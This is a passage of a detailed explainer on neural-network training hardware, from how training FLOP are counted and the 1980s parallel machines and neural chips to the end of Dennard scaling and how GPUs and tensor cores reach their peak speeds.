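# Computing hardware for training neural networks since the late 1980s: GPUs, neuromorphic chips and whether compute is still a bottleneck

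## What training compute is and how it is counted

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training uses arithmetic to search for values that make the function's outputs useful. In the late 1980s researchers did that arithmetic on general-purpose computers. Most of it now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which apply one instruction to many data items at once, and on similar accelerators. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, shows that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. It puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, a GPU model that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Neuromorphic chips, whose design is partly modelled on the brain, are a separate line of hardware, and some neuromorphic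 machines have a million cores or more.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one network, and any comparison across four decades of machines depends on it. The two common ways of calculating it agree only if the person counting applies a few conventions consistently.

### One step of training

The smallest possible network has one weight, which multiplies one input. If the weight is 0.5, the input is 3 and the right answer is 2, the forward pass computes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is 0.5 too low. The backward pass then computes the gradient, the rate at which a measure of the error changes with the weight. If that measure is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input, or −0.5 × 3 = −1.5. The gradient is negative, so a larger weight would reduce the error. Finally, the weight update takes a small step against the gradient. With a step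 size of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.65, and the same input now gives 1.95.

Real networks stack many layers, each with a grid of weights. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, every output is a sum of 1,000 products, so a forward pass through the layer takes a million multiplications and about as many additions. The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse order, because a layer's share of the error depends on how the later layers transformed its output. At each layer, it calculates the gradient for the layer's weights and the gradient for the layer's input, which the preceding layer needs to calculate its own gradients. Both calculations also require many multiplications and additions.

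Networks also contain other steps, such as rescaling a layer's outputs, but these add almost nothing to the count. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, measured the training of BERT, a Google language model, and found that matrix multiplication made up 99.80% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. The other 0.2% of operations took 39% of the time because they move a lot of data for each calculation. An operation count is therefore only an indirect measure of running time, though the exact split applies to one model and the GPUs of that period.

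### Operations, number formats and speeds

A FLOP is one floating-point addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s means FLOP per second. A teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s. Hardware usually performs a multiplication and the following addition as a single instruction. Chip makers and most published estimates count the pair as two operations, but Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some measuring tools count it as one. Some older papers use the petaFLOP/s-day, which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

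A number format defines how many bits a chip uses to store each value and how it divides them between the size of the number and its digits. FP32 uses 32 bits. BF16 uses 16, keeping the range of FP32 but giving up most of its precision. FP8 and FP4 reduce the number of bits further, to 8 and 4. Using fewer bits means less data to move and smaller circuits, so a chip can do more operations per second. On an H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed.

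By convention, all these operations count the same. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the rules for the institute's database of models, makes no adjustment for format, and neither do the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for companies that must report training compute under the EU's AI Act. This keeps the calculation simple, but it also means that some of the historical growth in FLOP is growth in less precise, less demanding operations.

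Peak throughput is the most operations per second that a chip can theoretically perform in a given number format. For the H100 in BF16, it is 989 teraFLOP/s. Some sources list 1,979 instead, including the University of Tübingen's table for its users, which marks the number with an asterisk. The larger number assumes sparsity, a mode in which half the weights in every small group are zero and the chip skips them. Ordinary training does not use this mode. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) corrects for sparsity in the advertised 360 petaFLOP/s of a newer Nvidia product, a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, by halving the figure, then divides by 72 to get 2,500 teraFLOP/s per GPU.

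No training run reaches its hardware's peak speed, mostly because the arithmetic units spend time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that each GPU delivered 380 to 430 teraFLOP/s, or 38 to 43% of peak. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, gives 20 to 60% as the usual range for language models.

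The standard measure of utilisation counts only the operations that the model mathematically requires. If the software discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them later, the repeated work does not count. The "GPU utilisation" on a monitoring screen is a different measure, which can stay high while a chip does little useful arithmetic, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out.

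### Counting from the hardware and from the model

Someone who knows what machines a developer used, and for how long, can multiply four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Running 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation takes about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 10,000 chips × 990 × 10^12 FLOP per second at peak × 0.4 utilisation × about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds.

The other method needs no knowledge of the hardware. It works from the size of the model and the amount of text, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words):

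training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts about 6 operations per parameter for each training token in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The forward pass accounts for 2 of these, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass accounts for the other 4, because it does two calculations that are each about as large as the forward pass. The weight update is left out because it happens so rarely that it adds little to the total. Llama 3, for example, processed 16 million tokens between updates.

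Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about what the 10,000 H100s could supply in 90 days.

Those figures are invented and were chosen to match. In a real training run, the two results can differ. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to do both calculations for Beam, a language model that the company trained on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. Each GPU has a peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s, the first stage of training lasted 21.9 days, and average utilisation was 18%. The calculation from the hardware gives 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while the calculation from the model gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

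Most of the gap comes from interruptions. The 18% is an average over the steps the machines executed, but the run recovered from failures 103 times, and only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the finished model. Correcting for this lowers the hardware count to 3.6 × 10^24, within 10% of the other figure.

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters. The formula uses the smaller number, because the larger one would make the answer 21 times too high. Repeated text counts each time the model processes it. Beam's training set held 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, but the model processed 23.8 trillion because many were repeated.

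The factor of 6 also misses the work a transformer does to compare each token with others in the same passage. This work involves no parameters and grows with the length of the passage, so the omission matters more for long texts. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. For the 8-billion-parameter model in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, with passages of 8,192 tokens, the comparisons make up 22% of the total.

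Outsiders usually have to guess at least one figure, most often the utilisation. Even with such guesses, the two methods differed by at most a factor of two in earlier work cited by Erben and colleagues. The European Commission accepts a 30% margin of error from companies that know their own figures. Epoch AI says that even the entries labelled "confident" in its database may be off by a factor of three. Errors of this size matter little in a history where training compute grew by many powers of ten, but they make it unreliable to rank two models whose estimates differ by half.

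A larger source of disagreement is what to include in the total. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer later discards, but leaves out failed experiments and safety tests. Many published figures cover only the first long stage of training, on text, which used to account for nearly all the computation. After this stage, Reflection AI ran about four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on roughly 10,500 GPUs. This took more than twice as many GPU-days as the first stage, although most of those GPUs were producing attempts rather than updating weights. The 3.3 × 10^24 figure includes none of this reinforcement learning.

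### Why numbers of cores do not compare

The word "core" appears on the specification sheets of very different machines. A CPU core is a complete processor that fetches its own instructions, controls the order in which it runs them, and can run a different program from the other cores. Server chips have dozens of them, sometimes a few hundred.

A CUDA core, as Nvidia uses the term, is an arithmetic lane that performs one multiply-add at a time and carries out the same instruction as the lanes beside it. An H100 has 16,896 CUDA cores. It also has 528 tensor cores, which each multiply small matrices in a single instruction. Dividing the chip's peak speeds by these counts gives about 4 billion FLOP/s for a CUDA core at FP32 and 1.9 trillion for a tensor core at BF16, a factor of nearly 500.

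A core on a neuromorphic chip is typically a block of memory that holds the connection strengths for a group of simulated neurons, plus circuitry that updates those neurons when signals arrive. IBM's TrueNorth chip, for example, has 4,096 cores with 256 neurons in each. But the million cores of SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine at the University of Manchester, are small general-purpose processors, much closer to CPU cores.

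Training compute therefore can't be estimated from a core count without knowing how many operations each core performs per second, and in which number format. Even Epoch AI's guide to estimating compute uses "# of cores" for the number of chips in its hardware formula. Anyone who entered the number of CUDA cores for a run on H100s would overstate the training compute by a factor of almost 17,000.

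### What "compute is the bottleneck" can mean

"Compute is the bottleneck in machine learning" can mean three different things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

The most modest claim about compute as a bottleneck is that more of it would improve results. Kaplan and colleagues found that language models' error on unseen text fell smoothly as compute rose, by about 11% for each tenfold increase, provided that the model and the dataset grew to match. Even if more compute improves results, the money might be better spent on something else.

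A stronger claim is that nothing else would improve results as much as more compute. Epoch AI comes close to saying this when it writes that the story of AI progress "is dominated by scale". Testing the claim requires a common measure for better hardware and better methods, and Reflection AI describes one. Its researchers train a series of models by a standard recipe and fit a curve of error against compute. They then train with a changed recipe and use the curve to find how much compute the old one would have needed to do equally well. If the old recipe would have needed 1.5 times as much, the change helped as much as a 50% increase in compute. A year's improvement in methods can then be compared with a year's improvement in hardware. The two are not fully separate, though, because the researchers had to train models of up to 6 billion parameters to find out which changes worked, and a lab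 with fewer chips could have tried fewer of them.

Evidence that more compute helps does not establish the boldest claim, that enough compute would suffice with existing methods and data. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish when either model size or the amount of data stays fixed while the other grows, so a lab with unlimited chips but a small collection of text would soon gain little. The claim also has a historical form, that the networks of the late 1980s would have worked if their designers had had modern machines. One could test this by training an old design with its original method on current hardware, first on data from its own time and then on today's.

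## What neural networks were trained on from the late 1980s to the early 2000s

In the late 1980s, nearly everyone who trained neural networks did so in software, on computers designed for other work. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, a reprint of a February 1989 article, quotes a consultant, Tom Schwartz, who put the share of such simulations at 99%. Carver Mead (2022) recalls the same assumption, although he was by then building the analogue chips from which neuromorphic hardware descends. The usual training method was backpropagation, which repeats a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update. The best-known networks had between about 10,000 and 100,000 connections.

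### Workstations, supercomputers and parallel machines

Most researchers had a single-processor desktop workstation from a maker such as Sun Microsystems, or shared a minicomputer such as Digital Equipment's VAX. Both did roughly one arithmetic operation at a time. Vector supercomputers were faster because one instruction covered whole lists of numbers, and the arithmetic unit started on each pair of numbers before it had finished the previous pair. Cray built the fastest of these machines, and Convex sold a smaller one, the C-1.

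*An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (Witbrock and Zagha, 1989) describes a project at Carnegie Mellon University that trained networks to recognise spoken digits. Even on a C-1, a typical run of around 10,000 passes through the recordings took about a week. The group's real goal was to transcribe continuous English, for which they wanted a machine several orders of magnitude faster.

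Parallel machines divided the work among many processors. Carnegie Mellon's Warp had ten processors in a row, called cells, each with a peak of 10 million FLOP/s, and a complete system cost about $350,000. Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues (1988), in *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed*, first gave each cell a tenth of the network's units, but the speed of the cells' memory limited the computation. In March 1988 they began dividing up the training examples instead. Nine cells held ten examples each while the weights streamed through them, so a cell could use each weight ten times whenever it arrived. The tenth cell summed the changes and updated the weights. The drawback was that the weights were updated only once every 90 examples. Warp took about 3.5 hours to train a network of 105,084 connections that located the road for a self-driving van.

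Thinking Machines' Connection Machine CM-2 had up to 65,536 processors, but each worked on only one bit at a time. Every 32 processors shared one floating-point unit, so the largest model had 2,048 units for the arithmetic that training mostly consists of. In *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues spread each 32-bit weight across a group of 32 processors, one bit in each. The group could then run 32 copies of the network, each on a different example, while storing the weights only once.

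IBM's experimental GF11 had 566 processors that all executed the same instruction at once, with a combined peak of 11.4 billion FLOP/s. Witbrock and Zagha put a full copy of the network on every processor, gave each processor its own share of the examples, and summed the processors' weight changes at the end of a pass.

### Connections per second

Researchers of the time measured a machine's speed by how many connections, the weighted links between units, it could process per second. They seldom quoted FLOP/s. Running a trained network takes 2 FLOP per connection. For training, they usually reported connection updates per second, counting each connection once after both the forward and backward passes had processed it.

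Witbrock and Zagha calculated that a connection update takes 6 FLOP, as in today's formula for language models. In the first layer of weights it takes only 4, because no earlier layer needs a gradient. NETtalk, a network that learned to convert written English into speech sounds, was the common benchmark. It averaged 4.23 FLOP per update because almost nine-tenths of its 13,826 connections were in the first layer.

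The training speeds below are from Witbrock and Zagha's comparison. The last column uses the NETtalk factor, except for the CM-2. Half the connections in the CM-2's test network were in the first layer, so it needed 5 FLOP per connection.

| Machine | Million connection updates per second | Million FLOP/s, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| VAX-11/780 minicomputer | 0.027 | 0.11 |
| Sun 3/160 workstation with floating-point accelerator | 0.034 | 0.14 |
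| Convex C-1 | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Cray-2 | 7 | 30 |
| Warp, 10 cells | 20 | 85 |
| CM-2 | 40 | 200 |
| GF11, 356 processors | 901 | 3,800 |

The fastest machine in the table was more than 30,000 times as fast as the slowest. GF11 reached 3.8 billion FLOP/s, which was 54% of the combined peak speed of the 356 processors that worked reliably at the time. That is a higher utilisation than Meta got from its H100s.

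These speeds are less comparable than they look. Zhang and colleagues' headline speed for the CM-2, 180 million connections per second, was for the forward pass alone, but their table set it beside Warp's training speed of 17 million. The CM-2's training speed was 40 million, projected for 65,536 processors from a test on 4,096. Software made as much difference as hardware. Alexander Singer wrote a different training program for the CM-2, which Witbrock and Zagha estimated ran at 400 to 650 million.

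A high update rate also did not guarantee fast learning. GF11 reached 901 million by changing the weights only once per pass through NETtalk's 12,022 examples. NETtalk could learn its task in 10 passes if the weights changed after every example, and Witbrock and Zagha doubted that 10 changes, each pooled over a full pass, could do as well. They estimated that updating after every 512 examples would cut GF11's speed to about 180 million, because the processors would spend most of their time exchanging weight changes and moving data.

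Ten passes through NETtalk's examples require 1.7 billion connection updates, or about 7 × 10^9 FLOP. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg first trained the network on a Ridge 32 minicomputer, which performed 50,000 updates per second and so would have needed about nine hours. Warp would have needed less than two minutes.

### The zip code network of 1989

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained a network at AT&T's Bell Laboratories to read handwritten digits from US mail. The network is a good reference case for the period because it worked on a real task and the group reported enough to calculate its training compute. It had about 65,000 connections. Training consisted of 23 passes through 7,291 small images and took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation.

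The calculation has three steps:

connection updates = 65,000 × 7,291 × 23 ≈ 1.1 × 10^10

training compute ≈ 6 × 1.1 × 10^10 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP

achieved speed ≈ 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP ÷ 259,200 seconds ≈ 250,000 FLOP/s

The total is approximate, of the order of 10^11. The factor of 6 is slightly too high for the first layer, but the formula leaves out the extra operations the group used to estimate second derivatives of the error. The speed, a quarter of a megaFLOP/s, corresponds to about 42,000 connection updates per second, close to the workstation figures in the table. In 2022, a laptop repeated the training in about 90 seconds. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took roughly 600 trillion times as much computation.

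Applying the language-model formula directly to this network would make the total almost seven times too small, because the formula counts parameters instead of connections. The network was convolutional, so it applied the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and its 65,000 connections shared only 9,760 adjustable values. Each image therefore required many multiplications and additions per shared weight.

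In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained the same laboratory's next digit network, which had 98,442 connections, on 9,840 images for 30 passes. Training again took about three days, on a newer workstation, the Sun SPARCstation 1. It required 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP, at about 0.7 megaFLOP/s. The group ran the finished network on a digital signal processor, a chip designed for fast repetitive arithmetic on sound and images. The chip's peak speed was 25 megaFLOP/s, about 37 times the speed the workstation achieved in training.

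By 1998 LeCun's group had trained a larger network, LeNet-5, with about 340,000 connections. Training took 20 passes through 60,000 images, or about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP. A single 200-megahertz processor in a Silicon Graphics server did this in two to three days, at around 10 megaFLOP/s. The compute used had grown almost 40-fold in nine years, or about 1.5-fold a year, but the training time had hardly changed. This suggests that the researchers chose networks they could train in a tolerable time. LeNet-5 would have taken six weeks to train at the SPARCstation's speed. Its designers said that nobody considered such a network in 1989, partly because of the training time and partly because they had too little data.

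### What DARPA's advisers thought the field needed

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) commissioned a national review of neural networks that ran from October 1987 to February 1988. For MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), panels of researchers heard about 250 presentations and plotted machines, applications and animals on a single chart by how many connections each could store and how many it could process per second.

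An IBM PC/AT could process 25,000 connections per second, and a Cray X-MP could process 50 million but store only 2 million. The panels preferred the MX-1/16, an experimental machine that combined 16 signal processors and was expected to process 120 million connections per second and store 50 million. They found that supercomputers offered little more than systems costing far less, and that massively parallel machines were hard to program, which limited their use in research. The panels estimated that the tools of the day could process roughly 10^7 connections per second, compared with 10^9 for a fly and 10^16 for a human. The biological figures treat a synapse as one multiplication and addition, so they are at best a rough guide to the computing power needed to match an animal.

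Lincoln Laboratory concluded that inadequate storage, speed and flexibility had restricted research. Its panels reviewed 77 applications, selected 11 for closer study, and found only four in practical use, all on personal computers. The 11 needed only a small part of the existing computing capacity, but their developers had mostly worked without funding and had chosen problems that fitted a cheap computer. Their low demand is therefore weak evidence that more computing power would not have helped. The panels also acknowledged that they knew too little about how training time would grow for large, real-world problems, so nobody could say how much hardware a useful vision or speech system would need.

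Even so, they expected that within five or six years new technology would be able to store 10^10 connections and process 10^12 per second. They counted on gallium arsenide circuits instead of silicon, chips that mixed analogue and digital circuits, and optical devices. They concluded that research "will not face major hardware bottlenecks" in that period if the government funded a balanced development programme. According to Popular Science, the recommended budget was $400 million over eight years, and DARPA projected that networks could approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system within five years.

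Siemens's SYNAPSE-1, a leading neural computer of 1992, processed 5 × 10^9 connections per second, 1/200 of the forecast rate. Its 128 megabytes of weight memory could hold less than 2% of the expected 10^10 connections.

### The first neural chips

SYNAPSE-1 was one of many attempts to build hardware specifically for neural networks. SIGARCH, the computer architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, lists at least a dozen commercial and academic systems from the United States and Europe. They divide roughly into analogue chips, which were very fast but imprecise, and digital chips, which were slower but could usually both train and run a network.

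An analogue chip needs very little circuitry to multiply. A voltage represents the input, the conductance of a small circuit represents the weight, and the current that flows is their product. When many such circuits feed the same wire, their currents add up. Intel's ETANN of 1989 had 64 neurons and 10,240 weights, which it stored as electric charge, and could process about 2 billion connections per second. *Analog CMOS Neural Network with 32k Connections and a Programmable Architecture* (1990) describes a Bell Labs chip with 256 neurons of 128 connections each, which processed over 100 billion connections per second on less than 800 milliwatts. That was more than a hundred times GF11's training speed, but in the chip's basic mode each weight was a single bit, and the chip ran only the forward pass.

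Low precision hinders training a network much more than running one. ETANN's weights had about 6 bits of precision, or 64 levels. If they spanned the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring levels were about 0.03 apart, and a training step that should have changed a weight by 0.001 would have changed nothing. Backpropagation normally takes small steps like this, and Warp's programmers relied on this when they held the weights fixed for 90 examples at a time. Users of ETANN therefore trained on an ordinary computer and wrote the weights to the chip. They could also run the chip during training to measure its errors, but the computer still calculated the weight changes.

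Bell Labs's ANNA chip, from the early 1990s, did its multiplication in analogue but had digital inputs and outputs. It used 6-bit weights and 3-bit signals and could recognise more than 1,000 characters per second with networks like LeCun's. It had no circuits for training. *A Neurocomputer Board Based on the ANNA Neural Network Chip*, by Sackinger, Boser and Jackel, describes a board that combined the chip with a digital signal processor so that the board could run a whole application.

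Such a board needed the second processor because running the network was only part of the job. In Le Cun and colleagues' 1989 digit reader, the signal processor could classify more than 30 resized digits per second, but the complete system managed only 10 to 12, mainly because resizing the images took so long. An infinitely fast neural chip would at most have doubled the complete system's output.

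The digital machines gave up some speed for accuracy and flexibility. Adaptive Solutions' CNAPS chip had 64 simple processors that executed the same instruction on 8-bit or 16-bit integers. It could process more than a billion connections per second, and users could also program it to run backpropagation. Physicists used CNAPS boards in the H1 experiment in Hamburg, where networks helped decide which particle collisions to record. SYNAPSE-1 could also train networks. Its special chips multiplied matrices of 16-bit numbers, and more conventional processors did the less demanding steps.

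Researchers at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley built two machines to train their own large speech recognition networks. The Ring Array Processor, or RAP, linked up to 40 commercial signal processors and calculated in 32-bit floating point. It could run a network at 574 million connections per second and train one at 106 million. T0, a single-chip vector processor with 16-bit multipliers, followed in 1995. The institute used it on a plug-in board for Sun workstations. Both machines could also run the many other calculations that speech recognition needs.

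Intel developed its second neural network chip, the Ni1000, with the company Nestor. Tech Monitor reported that it was fully digital, with 1,024 neurons and a small controller that managed learning on the chip. Intel and Nestor said it performed 20 billion operations per second, enough to recognise thousands of characters in the time a personal computer needed for 10 to 100. It learned mostly by storing typical patterns and comparing new inputs with them, so it did not speed up backpropagation, which most researchers used.

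None of these products lasted. *Wireless Sensor Networks as Parallel and Distributed Hardware Platform* (2025) describes the effort as mainly academic, without notable commercial success, and attributes this to chips that were too small and too closely fitted to one algorithm. This explains the failure of ETANN and ANNA better than that of CNAPS, SYNAPSE-1 or T0, which users could program for different networks and which were much faster than the workstations of the time. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) gives two reasons that also apply to the programmable machines. Each new version required custom silicon, which small projects could not keep paying for, and the projects shared no software, so a program for one could not be used on another.

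*From Spin Torque Nano-Oscillators to Memristors* (2014) states that chips such as ETANN could not compete with desktop computers. By 1998, LeNet-5's designers had written that progress in mainstream computers quickly made such exotic technology obsolete, although their own laboratory had built the ANNA chip.

### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and the end of rising clock speeds

Ordinary processors improved so quickly because of two regularities in chip manufacturing. The first is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components that makers can economically put on a chip doubles at regular intervals. In 1965 Moore, who later co-founded Intel, suggested that the number would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. The law concerns only the number of components, so it does not explain why chips also ran faster.

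Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM supplied that explanation in 1974. The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance C, the square of its voltage V and its clock frequency f:

power ∝ C × V² × f

If a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 times its original size and lowers the voltage by the same proportion, the capacitance also falls to 0.7 and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power becomes 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half. Its area becomes 0.7 × 0.7, also about half, so twice as many transistors fit in the same space. A chip of the same size can therefore have twice the transistors and run 40% faster without giving off more heat.

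From the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, smaller transistors and better processor design made single processors about 50% faster every year, so it was hard for a specialized chip to stay ahead. Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon told Popular Science that building a chip for just one network could take two or three years. If engineers began with a design ten times as fast as a current workstation and took three years to finish it, workstations would by then be about 3.4 (1.5³) times as fast. The new chip would go on sale only about three times as fast as a workstation, and would lose that advantage within another three years.

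A neural chip could benefit from the same shrinking transistors only if its maker redesigned it for every new generation of manufacturing. Intel could spread that cost over millions of processors for personal computers, but a company that sold neural chips to laboratories had no such volume. *XDANNG* (2009) describes general-purpose hardware as probably the toughest competitor of neural hardware because it benefited more often from new technology, and adds that it was easier to use. Users could run the same program faster by buying next year's computer.

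In the mid-2000s, manufacturers could no longer lower the supply voltage as they shrank transistors. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage if the chip is to stay fast. But a transistor with a low threshold never switches off completely, and its leakage current rises roughly tenfold for every 0.1-volt drop in the threshold. With the supply voltage fixed, shrinking a transistor and raising its frequency no longer reduced its power, so twice as many transistors in the same area produced twice the heat.

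Intel's main processor of 1989 ran at 25 megahertz, and its fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. That October the company cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version, and in 2005 it began selling chips with two processor cores. Chips kept gaining transistors, but manufacturers used most of the additional ones to add cores. A program written as a single sequence of instructions gained little from the extra cores, but neural network training could gain a great deal if someone rewrote the program to divide up the examples or the arithmetic, as the programmers of Warp, the CM-2 and GF11 had done in the late 1980s.

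## How a GPU reaches trillions of operations per second

GF11 used 356 processors to train a network at 3.8 billion FLOP/s. A GPU also applies one instruction to many data items at once, but it has thousands of arithmetic units on a single chip. Designers first built GPUs to calculate the colours of millions of pixels, which hardly depend on one another. The sums in a matrix multiplication are just as independent, so the same hardware suits both.

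Nvidia's V100 is a good example because it was the company's first GPU with tensor cores and Nvidia (2017) published its layout in detail. To run a network layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs on a batch of 512 examples, using 16-bit numbers, it multiplies a 512 × 1,024 grid of inputs by a 1,024 × 4,096 grid of weights. This produces about 2.1 million outputs, each the sum of 1,024 products. Each product takes one multiplication and one addition to the sum, so the layer takes about 4.3 billion FLOP.

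### What a CPU and a GPU do with their transistors

Designers optimise a CPU core to finish one sequence of instructions as soon as possible. The core predicts which way the program will branch, executes instructions out of order when that saves time, and keeps recently used data in large caches. All this uses far more energy than the arithmetic itself. In the talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist said that one instruction on an ARM A-15 core uses 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), of which adding two 16-bit integers accounts for 0.032 picojoules (Dally, 2023).

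A GPU leaves out most of this machinery and shares the rest among many threads. The programmer writes instructions for a single thread, which might calculate a few of the outputs, and launches thousands of copies. The GPU groups the threads into warps of 32 (unrelated to Carnegie Mellon's Warp machine) and fetches and decodes each instruction once per warp. If threads in a warp take different branches, the warp runs the branches one after another, and the threads not on the current branch sit idle. Matrix multiplication has almost no branches, so it loses little time to this. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme as a more flexible descendant of the single-instruction designs in earlier parallel computers.

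The V100 has 80 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which run independently. Each SM contains 64 FP32 lanes in four groups of 16, and each group has its own scheduler, which chooses the next warp of 32 threads to run. One instruction for a warp therefore occupies a group's 16 lanes for two clock cycles.

### One matrix multiplication, tile by tile

The simplest program would fetch two numbers from the GPU's off-chip memory for every multiplication. At 2 bytes per number, it would read 8.6 gigabytes for the example layer. The V100's memory delivers 900 gigabytes per second, so the transfer would take 9.5 milliseconds, about 280 times as long as the arithmetic at full speed. It would also waste energy. According to Dally's figures, an FP32 multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules, while reading a 32-bit number from off-chip memory uses 640. Reading it from a small memory beside the arithmetic units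 uses only 5.

Programmers avoid most of these reads by tiling, which means calculating the outputs in square blocks. A typical program might divide the 512 × 4,096 outputs into 128 tiles of 128 × 128 and give each tile to a block of 256 threads. The GPU places a whole block on one SM, where its threads can exchange data through shared memory, a fast on-chip store of up to 96 kilobytes. The threads then work through the tile in rounds:

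1. They copy a strip of the inputs, 128 rows by 32 columns, and the matching strip of weights into shared memory. Together the strips take up 16 kilobytes.
2. Each thread moves the values it needs into registers, the storage closest to the lanes, and adds the products to 64 running sums that it also keeps in registers.
3. After 32 rounds the sums are complete, and the threads write them to off-chip memory.

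Each number loaded into shared memory takes part in 128 multiplications, so the SMs fetch 67 megabytes instead of 8.6 gigabytes. Neighbouring tiles use many of the same strips, and the second-level (L2) cache, which all the SMs share, can supply some of them without another read from off-chip memory.

Even so, a read from off-chip memory takes hundreds of clock cycles. CPU caches are designed to avoid this wait, whereas a GPU scheduler switches to another warp whose data has already arrived. The switch takes no time because every warp keeps its own registers while it is on the SM. A V100 SM can hold 64 warps, or 2,048 threads, so the whole chip can hold 163,840 threads for its 5,120 lanes. Its registers total 20 megabytes, more than three times the size of the L2 cache.

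Registers are still scarce. An SM has 65,536 of them, so if it runs 2,048 threads, each can have only 32. A thread with 64 running sums might need 128, which limits the SM to 512 threads and gives the scheduler fewer warps to choose from. Good matrix programs compensate by requesting the next strips while they are still working on the current ones.

The number of tiles also affects how much of the GPU is used. If each SM handles one tile at a time, 80 tiles run in the first wave and the other 48 in the second. This leaves 32 SMs idle in the second wave, so a fifth of the capacity across the two waves is unused. Tiles of 64 × 64 would divide the work more evenly, but each number would be used in only 64 multiplications.

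### Peak speed and the matrix instruction

A lane can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so the peak speed is:

peak FLOP/s = lanes × 2 × clock rate

The V100 has 5,120 FP32 lanes and a maximum clock rate of 1.53 gigahertz. The formula gives 5,120 × 2 × 1.53 × 10^9 = 15.7 × 10^12, which matches the 15.7 teraFLOP/s that Nvidia advertises. The formula can also be used to estimate a chip's clock rate from its listed speed. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) reports more than 28,000 lanes for Rubin, Nvidia's current flagship. Rubin's listed FP32 speed of 130 teraFLOP/s therefore implies a clock rate of about 2.3 gigahertz.

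A tensor core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third to the result. Each of the 16 outputs needs four multiply-adds, so the core does 64 per clock cycle where a lane does one. For the V100's 640 tensor cores:

640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 × 10^9 = 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is eight times the speed of the FP32 lanes on the same chip at the same clock rate. Tensor cores fit so much arithmetic into a small space partly because they multiply 16-bit numbers, although they can add the products in FP32.

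The matrix instruction also reduces the work of fetching instructions and operands. Sixty-four separate multiply-adds would read three operands each, or 192 in total, while the matrix instruction reads 48. Dally estimates that a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch its operands. A single 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so this overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. A matrix instruction has the same 30-picojoule overhead but does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic. In Nvidia's tests, 16-bit matrix multiplication on the V100 ran more than nine times as fast as FP32 matrix multiplication on its predecessor, the P100, which had no tensor cores. The corresponding peak speeds differed by a factor of 12.

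Later tensor cores handle larger matrices. An H100 has fewer tensor cores than a V100, but each core does almost ten times as many 16-bit operations per second.

Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) takes this approach further. Most versions are built around grids of 128 × 128 multipliers. The weights stay in place while the inputs move across the grid, one multiplier per clock cycle, and the partial sums pass from each multiplier to the next. Each input is therefore used in 128 multiply-adds every time it is read, compared with four in a V100 tensor core. The compiler plans the movement of data in advance, so TPUs do not hide delays by switching between thousands of threads. A large grid suits only large matrices. A matrix with 100 columns, for example, would leave 28 of the grid's 128 columns idle.

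### When memory sets the limit

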